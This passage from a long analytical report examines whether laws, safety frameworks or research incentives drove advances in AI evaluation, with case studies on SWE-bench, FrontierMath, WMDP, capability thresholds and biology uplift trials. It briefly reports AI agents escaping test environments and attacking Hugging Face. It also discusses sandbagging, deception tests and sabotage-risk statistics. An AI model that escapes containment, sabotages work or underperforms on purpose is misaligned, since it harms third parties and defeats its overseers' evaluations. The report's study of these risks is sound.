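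Academics had found related problems before OpenAI's audit. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which 32.67% of successful solutions were for tasks whose issue or comments already contained the answer. It also cites a 2025 study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for files in SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. To prevent another way of cheating, Epoch AI deleted the part of each project's history where an agent could look up the human fix.

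OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It mentioned its Preparedness Framework, but mainly argued that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected better coding. A purely commercial motive is hard to rule out, since scores stuck near 80% no longer helped to sell new models. However, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, even though Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on it, as Latent Space observed. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had stopped using SWE-bench long before. The field would probably have abandoned Verified even without OpenAI's audit, but with less understanding of its flaws.

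Some developers screened the tasks instead. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents another coding benchmark, reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it checked Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only a few months. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark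 was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 70%, but the best score was already above that. Some faults raise scores, because the engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that missed important parts of the job, so an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI was less likely to find this fault in its audit of Verified because it had looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

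OpenAI gave both safety and research reasons for the Pro audit. It said accurate measurements matter for decisions about releasing models, including those under the Preparedness Framework, and that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases and distort research priorities. A company with no safety framework would still have had the research reason.

### What one case can show

SWE-bench is evidence that a safety framework can lead a company to repair a method that academics created. It doesn't show that the framework was necessary, and Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, even though safety frameworks don't cover mathematics. SWE-bench is also a poor guide to subjects such as biological weapons, where there is no large market for a more capable model. It is unusually well documented because so many companies cared about the scores. Outsiders might never hear whether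 a developer had repaired or neglected an obscure test of dangerous capabilities.

The case also suggests that some of the improvement in evaluation came from the models themselves, which became good enough to expose faults that careful people had missed. None of the three views emphasises this cause. In 2024, OpenAI had safety and commercial reasons to get the repair right, paid for three reviews of every task and discarded anything doubtful, but it still kept about 82 tasks that its later reviewers considered flawed. Watkins explained that it is much easier to find a fault by examining a very capable agent's best attempt than by only reading the task. By July 2026, OpenAI was using AI agents to do much of the checking.

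## Whether advances followed governance demand in time and by subject

SWE-bench is only one case, so comparing dates is a broader check. If laws and public promises caused the advances, most advances should have come after them. Comparing subjects can help answer questions that dates leave open, because governments worry a great deal about biological weapons and very little about whether a model can solve hard mathematics problems.

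### Two timelines

Here are the main laws and commitments alongside eight advances in evaluation. The advances include Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath and WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

| Date | Governance demand | Advance in evaluation methods |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework | |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | SWE-bench |
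| November 2023 | | Apollo Research's deception test |
| March 2024 | | WMDP |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | SWE-bench Verified |
| November 2024 | | Miller's methods for error bars |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order | |
| March 2025 | | METR's time horizon |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice | |
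| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | NIST's statistical models |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders a classified benchmarking process | FrontierMath correction |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require audits | |

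Six of the eight advances came before any developer had an enforceable duty to evaluate its models or publish a safety framework. Biden's executive order required officials to collect developers' test results but largely let developers choose the tests. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine violators until a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's law took effect between those two dates.

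The other two advances came after California's law, but neither was a response to it. NIST's work on statistical models is voluntary, and no law or safety framework depends on FrontierMath scores.

Someone else might choose a different set of eight, and any list of published advances is a biased sample. The EU is paying for tests that it will keep private, and the American benchmarking process is classified, so some methods that governance demand produces may never appear on a public list. The dates show that enforceable law did not cause most of the published advances.

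Voluntary commitments fit the dates better. Anthropic's framework came before all eight advances, but it preceded SWE-bench and the deception test by only one or two months, which was too little time to have prompted them. A commitment could have influenced the other six.

The commitments also influenced the laws. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. It also wrote that the principles behind these frameworks had helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the dates support the claim. Legislators could ask for capability thresholds partly because companies had already tried to write some.

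Technical standards for part of the EU's AI Act missed the legal deadline. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2027. Legal 500 reports that one official reason was the late arrival of harmonised standards, the agreed specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. These standards cover much more than testing, and the duties have little to do with weapons.

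### Work done in expectation of law

EU legislators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so developers and evaluators had about 20 months' notice of the duties for general-purpose models. Anyone who wanted to sell tests to developers or advise regulators on testing had a reason to start early.

Apollo Research's deception test shows how hard it is to tell when researchers began to expect government demand. Apollo demonstrated some of its work at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, days after Biden's executive order listed AI evading human control through deception among its concerns. Apollo must have started the work before the order. But Britain had announced the summit in June, so a new evaluation company could already see that governments were interested.

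The test's later improvement owed more to other researchers than to the executive order. Apollo Research explained its methods in a comment to NIST, which had asked for advice under the order. In the test, the model could write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad. Apollo worried that the scratchpad itself might lead the model to play the part of a deceiver, so it ran the experiment again without one. After feedback from outside researchers, it also ran another variation and revised its analysis. Apollo credits the changes to ordinary scientific criticism.

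If expected American regulation was driving the work, the work should have slowed after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But METR published its time horizon two months later, and NIST, a government agency, went on to develop better statistical methods. However, METR must have done most of its research before the revocation, and European and state laws were still coming. The continued work is therefore only weak evidence that expected law did not matter.

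Expectations in the United States have changed again since October 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive action, but Congress has not passed a statute overriding them. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

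Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If better tests for this risk appear in 2027, the bill may not be the cause, because METR was already assessing how much AI sped up Anthropic's research in October 2026, before Trahan published her changes.

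### What the EU is paying for

The clearest documentary evidence of governance demand is a public tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. In it, the EU's AI Office sought contractors to help with specific enforcement tasks under the Act. The Act allows the office to monitor compliance and evaluate models, and the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

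The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million. Five of the tender's six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth is for software and methods to test AI agents on complex tasks, and none is for mathematics.

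The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on risk models, scenarios and thresholds to guide the tests. The European Commission also asked for new evaluation tools for its private use, a standard procedure for assessing risk, and red-teaming and uplift trials on request. This is close to what Karnofsky hoped commitments would do, because the test designers start from a decision that somebody has to make. The contractors must also fit existing public tests into the new framework, so the Commission is selecting methods as well as commissioning them.

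FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work, so some results may not arrive until 2029. SecureBio (2026), a partner in the group, said this was its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

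The purpose, the money and the date all support the governance-demand explanation in this case. The AI Office needed tests for its new legal tasks, and FAR.AI announced the award six months before the enforcement powers began. But the tender shows investment, and nobody can yet judge whether the resulting tests will be better than existing ones. The sum is also modest, considerably smaller than METR's share of the Audacious Project grant, which was about $17 million.

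The EU was also writing some of its requirements while it was buying the tests. On a page about AI agents, the European Commission called its regulatory thinking "only preliminary" and cited the tender as part of its response. In June 2026, less than two months before the enforcement powers began, the Commission was still inviting experts to a workshop on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be.

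Since August, the law's visible effect has been that regulators have sent companies questions. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked the largest developers how they had used outside experts to test their models. Such questions could push companies to test more carefully, but four months is too short to expect new methods.

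### How WMDP's stated purpose changed

Researchers also state their purposes in their papers, but WMDP shows that these statements should be read cautiously. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test knowledge related to weapons without revealing the most dangerous details.

WMDP left 122 biology questions out of its public set because they contained sensitive information. Two models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute. WMDP was also meant to test "unlearning", which means removing chosen knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact, because it could show whether the dangerous knowledge was gone.

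The 2024 conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* begins with Biden's executive order and its concern about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A revised version from November 2026 begins with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead, though the benchmark still has 3,668 questions. The plan came out in July 2025, 16 months after the benchmark, so the plan cannot have been a reason for creating it.

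Biden's order preceded the paper by only about four months. The paper has 57 authors, and its questions needed expert writing and careful filtering, so work on it probably began before the order. Mentioning the order was a sensible way to explain why the work mattered, and the later change kept that explanation up to date. Neither version is good evidence of why the work began.

The abstract then gives a more specific reason for creating WMDP. Governments and large AI companies were building tests for dangerous capabilities but keeping them private, and those tests covered only a few routes to misuse. Li and colleagues wanted a public test that outside researchers could use to make models safer. If governance demand had encouraged the private tests, it also contributed indirectly to WMDP, because those tests left a need for a public one.

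WMDP's acknowledgements fit the view that people worried about risk drove the work. One author had a fellowship in AI existential safety, the study of whether AI could destroy humanity's future, and two had support from a training programme for safety researchers. WMDP therefore gives some support to both the first and third views, but its opening sentence is the weakest evidence for either.

### Mathematics as a control

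Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has strong research and commercial incentives but little governance demand. Developers want to show that their models can reason, and mathematicians want to know whether the models can help them.

FrontierMath's problems are original, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Each model must submit a short program that returns the answer, and a grading program checks the answer. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

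Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. Epoch AI then had experts review a random sample again and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate it compared to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet. It promised more review and offered rewards to people who found errors.

This estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and began a thorough human review. On 12 June, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

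The changelog shows where this figure comes from. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally difficult ones. It also removed five problems from the main set and seven from Tier 4, leaving 338:

(123 + 12 + 5 + 7) / (338 + 5 + 7) = 147 / 350 = 42%

If those 147 errors had each caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some of the errors may have been less serious.

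No law, commitment or official decision required Epoch to make this correction, so it is the best evidence that research incentives alone can bring about a large and expensive repair. Epoch's AI-assisted review also came two months before OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, so this way of finding errors did not depend on a safety framework either.

FrontierMath is an imperfect control. OpenAI, which has a safety framework, paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, although the framework does not cover mathematics. Epoch's purpose is to track AI progress for the public, which is closer to METR's motive than to that of a company selling a model. The third view may therefore explain part of the correction.

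Governance demand might still make repairs happen sooner. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified about ten months after SWE-bench, while Epoch took about 19 months to correct FrontierMath. But SWE-bench's tasks were public, so outsiders could report their faults, while Epoch kept almost all of FrontierMath's problems private. Customers also cared more about coding than advanced mathematics. With only one benchmark from each subject, any of these causes could explain the nine-month difference.

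### Hacking and biology

Cybersecurity has both kinds of incentive. Companies want models that find flaws in software, and governments want to know whether criminals could use the same models to attack it. Meta had published a benchmark for insecure code by the end of 2023, before any law on frontier models took effect. Both motives lead to similar tests, so progress in this subject provides little evidence for one view over the other.

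The American government has since created a stronger form of governance demand. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process. The process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls under a voluntary framework that allows the government up to 30 days' access before release. Because an official decision depends directly on the benchmarking result, the order should support the view that governance demand drives advances if the process produces good new tests. But the law firm warns that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies, and other researchers will find it even harder to judge the method.

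Tests for biological misuse have the least commercial demand, so most of their funding has to come from safety frameworks, governments or donors. SecureBio's two government contracts are good evidence that governance demand leads to funding for work the market would probably neglect.

That work has not yet given clear answers. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that were quick to run, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to settle the question.

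Biology's limited progress after more than two years of safety frameworks suggests that governance demand alone is not enough to make methods reliable. But biology is also much harder to measure than mathematics. FrontierMath gives a model's answer program 30 seconds to run, while a laboratory trial needs people, equipment and months of work, and developers may release stronger models before it ends. Governance demand has not overcome these difficulties so far, but the comparison cannot show how biology tests would have developed without that demand.

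### When better models cause both

Dates are unreliable evidence mainly because more capable models can cause both governance demand and new methods. As models improve, they reach top scores on old tests, and researchers need harder ones. The same improvement alarms governments, which pass laws or issue orders. The laws and the tests then appear at about the same time, even if neither caused the other.

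A chart of dates alone can put unrelated events side by side. After concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government told the company to suspend foreigners' access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone on 12 June 2026. Epoch released the corrected version of FrontierMath the same day. There is no reason to think the government's instruction led Epoch to fix its mathematics problems.

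Saturation was a familiar problem before most of these laws existed. Citing work from 2023, Apollo Research told NIST that models could quickly master benchmarks and make them useless. It suggested keeping tests away from developers, updating them regularly and combining them with red-teaming. Evaluators would have needed these remedies even without government interest.

A comparison between subjects can partly correct for this common cause. Suppose researchers published four new mathematics tests and four new biology tests in 2023, then ten and 12 in 2026. Biology gained eight tests a year, but mathematics gained six without governance demand. If both subjects would otherwise have grown at the same rate, governance demand explains only the difference:

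(12 − 4) − (10 − 4) = 2

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of equal growth may be wrong. Models might have improved faster in one subject, or companies might have had more money to spend on it. Methods also spread between subjects. Biology evaluators can use statistical methods developed for coding tests, and mathematicians can use software a government institute built for safety tests. If governance demand helps both subjects in this way, the calculation will underestimate its effect.

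FrontierMath still shows that faults in a test can lead to a major revision even when no policy depends on the score. This is evidence against crediting governance demand with every repair made while governments were becoming more active. The case for governance demand is strongest in biology, because research and commercial incentives explain the advances there least well.

### Incidents as another cause

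Accidents can change testing faster than laws or research. In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, including more than 700 OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The two companies responded by pausing some tests and changing how they ran others.

These companies already had safety frameworks, but the problem came to light only after real damage. They also had reasons to respond apart from the frameworks, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping their customers' trust. The changes mainly concern how safely tests are run, so they do not necessarily make the results more accurate.

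Incidents also increase governance demand. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed the incident reports the AI Act requires, but that these did not give a complete picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that later that month the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research together. If stricter European rules on testing follow, it will be hard to say how much of any improvement in evaluation methods came from the rules and how much from the incidents that prompted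 them.

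## Which methods only governance use could have produced

Crediting governance with a method can mean that, without governance, nobody would have built it, it would have come later, or few people would have used it. The first claim is the hardest to show, because one plausible alternative inventor refutes it. Defenders of immature tests need only one of the two weaker claims.

Five kinds of method are most likely to depend on governance, because they were designed around decisions about particular models. They are capability thresholds based on threat models, tests meant to show that a model lacks an ability, uplift trials, testing by outsiders before release, and safety cases together with standards for reporting results.

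### From a feared harm to a pass mark

Unlike a buyer comparing two models, a company with a capability threshold needs a pass mark. It can defend its choice of mark only by reasoning back from the harm it wants to prevent.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans handle risks from future models. Developers work out how a future model could cause harm and identify precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe or practical substitutes for the real activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model shows the precursor capabilities, they stop development or deployment until they have taken precautions.

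OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), for example, sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that developing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then emerge faster than its staff could identify and reduce them.

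The table below works through the chain for an imaginary company. All its numbers are invented.

| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | AI progress becomes five times as fast, and dangerous models arrive before anyone has safeguards for them |
| Steps to the harm | AI systems take over research jobs, the company runs thousands of copies, and each new model speeds up work on the next |
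| Precursor capability | Doubling the speed of the company's research |
| Proxy task | 200 research jobs, chosen at random from the company's records |
| Pass mark | The model completes 53% of the jobs as well as the company's staff would |
| Required response | The company protects the model's weights against theft by foreign governments before it trains a stronger model |

The pass mark comes from a simple calculation. Suppose AI systems do a share *a* of the research at 20 times human speed, and people do the rest as slowly as before. The research as a whole then speeds up by this factor:

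Speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/20)

If *a* is 0.53, people's work takes 47% of the original time and the AI systems' work takes about 3%, so research is about twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires *a* to be about 0.84. The company therefore has a warning period while its models improve from 53% to 84%, and it is betting that this will be long enough to improve its security.

Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions behind this kind of reasoning, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Several of them could fail here. An AI system might be poor at routine research jobs but discover a much better way to train models, and the proxy task would miss the danger. A new model might jump from 40% to 85% between tests, leaving no warning period. The testers might also fail to get the model's best performance.

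Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They currently see no way to justify most of the assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm in ways no human has considered. They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, defend them and submit them to outside experts, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate.

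### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky proposed "limit evals" in his December 2024 paper to address a related problem. Companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and their tests were far easier than the feared activity. A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that someone could, in principle, run and use for important decisions within about a year.

For hacking, Karnofsky suggested giving a model to people with the skills of a moderately resourced state programme and asking them to attack partners who had agreed to take part. For political persuasion, he suggested a randomised experiment to test whether an expert using AI could change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing. For AI research, he suggested tasks from the daily work of researchers and engineers, though some might take months to assess.

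Limit evaluations would be too slow and expensive to run often, but designers can use them to choose cheaper tests that a model would have to pass to pass the limit evaluation. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous capability. A model that does well on the limit evaluation might still be harmless in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, because no practical test remains that could determine whether the model is dangerous.

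Karnofsky also answered the worry that an AI system might speed up research in an unexpected way. Developers can track how quickly their models are improving overall and look for acceleration. This would detect a speed-up whatever its cause, but only after it had begun.

### Would anyone else have set these thresholds?

The tasks in such a chain do not depend on governance. For example, Karnofsky cites METR's RE-Bench as an early test of AI research ability, and anyone can use it to compare models with people without deciding what score would be too high.

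The pass mark is different, because choosing one means weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed danger. Someone who will not act on the result faces neither harm and has no basis for choosing. An academic could publish a proposed pass mark, but would gain little if nobody intended to use it.

People also seem unlikely to do this work without a reason, because it is unpleasant. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described how a team at Anthropic tried to set thresholds for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Existing tests, such as persuading someone to give $20 to charity, could be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. The team also had to decide which combinations of hacking, planning and social skills would be dangerous. Duvenaud called this "a big mess" and said the team felt unable to defend the resulting arguments.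 After months of work they built new tests, but he said these still did not show exactly where to put the thresholds.

People outside AI governance also set limits on risk. A security engineer decides how strong an attack a system must withstand. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer whose model exceeds a certain risk threshold, and a developer that fears lawsuits might set its own limit. Someone has to decide where to set a threshold, but that decision could be private. Lawsuits are a mixed case, because a developer has reason to fear them only where the law makes it liable.

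These private incentives weaken as the possible harm grows. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few developers or insurers could pay for a disaster of that size. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion loss than a $50 billion one. Insurance and liability would therefore probably have produced thresholds for fraud or faulty medical advice long before thresholds for biological weapons or automated AI research.

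The dates are also evidence for governance demand. Karnofsky wrote that the first major discussion of thresholds for catastrophic AI risks came in late 2023, and that most specific proposals since then had come from companies' voluntary policies. He helped develop the idea, so he may be quicker to notice its influence than the influence of earlier work in other fields. But no research group or insurer appears to have published comparable thresholds before the companies did.

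### Showing that a model cannot do something

A company that has set a threshold needs to show that its model scores below it. Poor results therefore help the company, so it has less reason than a developer competing on a leaderboard to look for prompts and tools that improve the model's performance.

OpenAI has tried to correct for this with rules about elicitation. Under its framework, tests should use the most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. It also chooses an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. If a model might be sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), OpenAI plans either to overcome this or to assume a cautious upper limit on its ability.

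The imaginary company shows how much difference a safety margin can make. Suppose its model completes 58 of the 200 research jobs, or 29%, which looks comfortably below the pass mark of 53%. With 200 jobs, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 34%. The testers think that better tools could add 12 points and that the model could gain another 10 before they next test it:

34 + 12 + 10 = 56

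The company therefore cannot rule out that the model will pass the threshold before the next test. A rival that only wanted to find the better model would have stopped at 29%.

Rare events require an even larger margin. Duvenaud's team took results from short interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might occur in a year of use, and worked back to a threshold. In an invented case, a model has 200,000 chances a year to sabotage its users' work, and the company will accept a 5% risk that it succeeds even once. The chance of success per attempt must then be below about one in four million. If testers saw no successes in 1,000 attempts, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in 1,000. They would need other evidence, such as proof that someone checks the model's work, to show that the risk was within the company's limit.

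Most of the techniques came from outside governance. Developers improve prompts and supporting software to make their products more useful, and the statistical methods are much older than language models. Academics also have a reason to test claims that models lack an ability, because they can publish a result that disproves one. METR would want strong elicitation even if only to find out how dangerous a model was.

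Academics and METR cannot produce a version of a commercial model that doesn't refuse harmful requests on their own. The developer has to make it or give them enough access to do so, and developers have little commercial reason to find out how well such a model could help with a weapon. Safety frameworks probably made this testing happen sooner and more often, while research incentives supplied most of the tools.

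### A trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. An uplift trial can measure this, but testing a model on its own cannot.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent eight weeks working alone on harmless tasks that required some of the skills needed to make a virus.

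The trial's main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group did that they estimated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may still have helped with parts of the work, since people who had it tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42,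 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because researchers who choose an analysis afterwards can favour one that finds an effect, even unintentionally.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the risk from current ones.

### Why a trial needs a threshold

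Whether this trial was inconclusive depends on how large an effect it was supposed to rule out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. It recommends choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement, before the trial begins. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, which excludes a fivefold improvement for these participants, tasks and models and could reassure a regulator worried only about uplift that large. The interval doesn't exclude a doubling, so a regulator worried about that would need a larger trial.

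The intended use also affects how researchers treat errors. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the uplift of concern and should use lenient corrections when testing several outcomes. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to show that any effect is too small to matter.

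*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By the standard formula, Hong and colleagues would then have needed roughly 130 people in each group instead of about 75, even if their original assumptions had been right. A scientist who wants to avoid publishing false discoveries has good reason to run the larger trial, but a safety official who lacks the resources for one might prefer the 0.05 level.

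Researchers may not want a pass-or-fail answer if they expect no decision to depend on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) ran volunteers through a trial protocol and concluded that formal hypothesis tests did not make sense for uplift studies. It noted that nobody was yet using such studies to make a "go/no-go" decision, and it preferred a detailed description of how AI changed the way people worked. This supports the view that governance demand shapes the statistics of uplift trials, although the paper's argument also implies that the demand was still weak by late 2025.

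### Would medicine have supplied the method anyway?

The randomised trial came from other fields, not from AI governance. Hong and colleagues followed reporting and statistical standards from medicine, registered their plan in advance and kept assessors from knowing which group had produced each sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts its 33 guidelines from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

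Other researchers were already running trials of AI assistance for ordinary purposes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites randomised studies of AI help with interpreting monitoring traces during childbirth and of chatbots that give medical advice to the public, as well as trials of AI agents that help security staff deal with phishing.

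These researchers would have met many of the problems specific to AI. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and the model may change during the trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and the AI group gained access to two new models partway through. A trial of AI tutors in schools would face the same difficulties, so somebody would have had to work out how to handle them.

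Vaccaro and colleagues found, however, that researchers in human-computer interaction had for decades used controlled experiments almost exclusively to study benign tasks. Trials of harmful abilities are harder, because researchers need safe substitutes for the real task and have to consider whether publishing the results would help criminals. They can also be very expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid work in a fully equipped laboratory.

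AI companies and safety organisations ran or supported many of the trials of harmful abilities. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies mostly lists work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Many of the studies had small samples or did not report their sample size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at several developers helped design or run it. Hong and colleagues cited government concern and the safety frameworks of Google and OpenAI among their reasons for studying biological risks.

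This suggests that governance demand brought the method to weapons-related skills sooner, but other explanations remain. A charity worried about pandemics might have paid for the trial without any safety framework. Governments were also interested in the question decades before anyone wrote a safety framework for AI. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory studied how easily nuclear weapons might spread by asking physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without classified information. The experiment had no comparison group, but it tested what capable newcomers could do with public knowledge.

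Without frameworks, researchers might also have relied longer on cheaper studies done entirely on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists one such study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' trial, which measured something different, but a company that had only the computer study could easily have overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

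Uplift trials seem to be spreading. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on such trials and reports that the trials increasingly inform decisions about AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the interviewees' work covered education and employment as well as biology and cybersecurity, so governance demand does not entirely explain the growing use of these trials.

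### Testers from outside the company

Outside testing of AI models would almost certainly have existed without safety frameworks, because companies already let outsiders test products before release for many commercial reasons. Software firms give early versions to selected customers and pay security specialists to break into their systems. Karnofsky's limit evaluation for hacking borrows from this practice, including the convention that testers report flaws to the owner and take no sensitive information.

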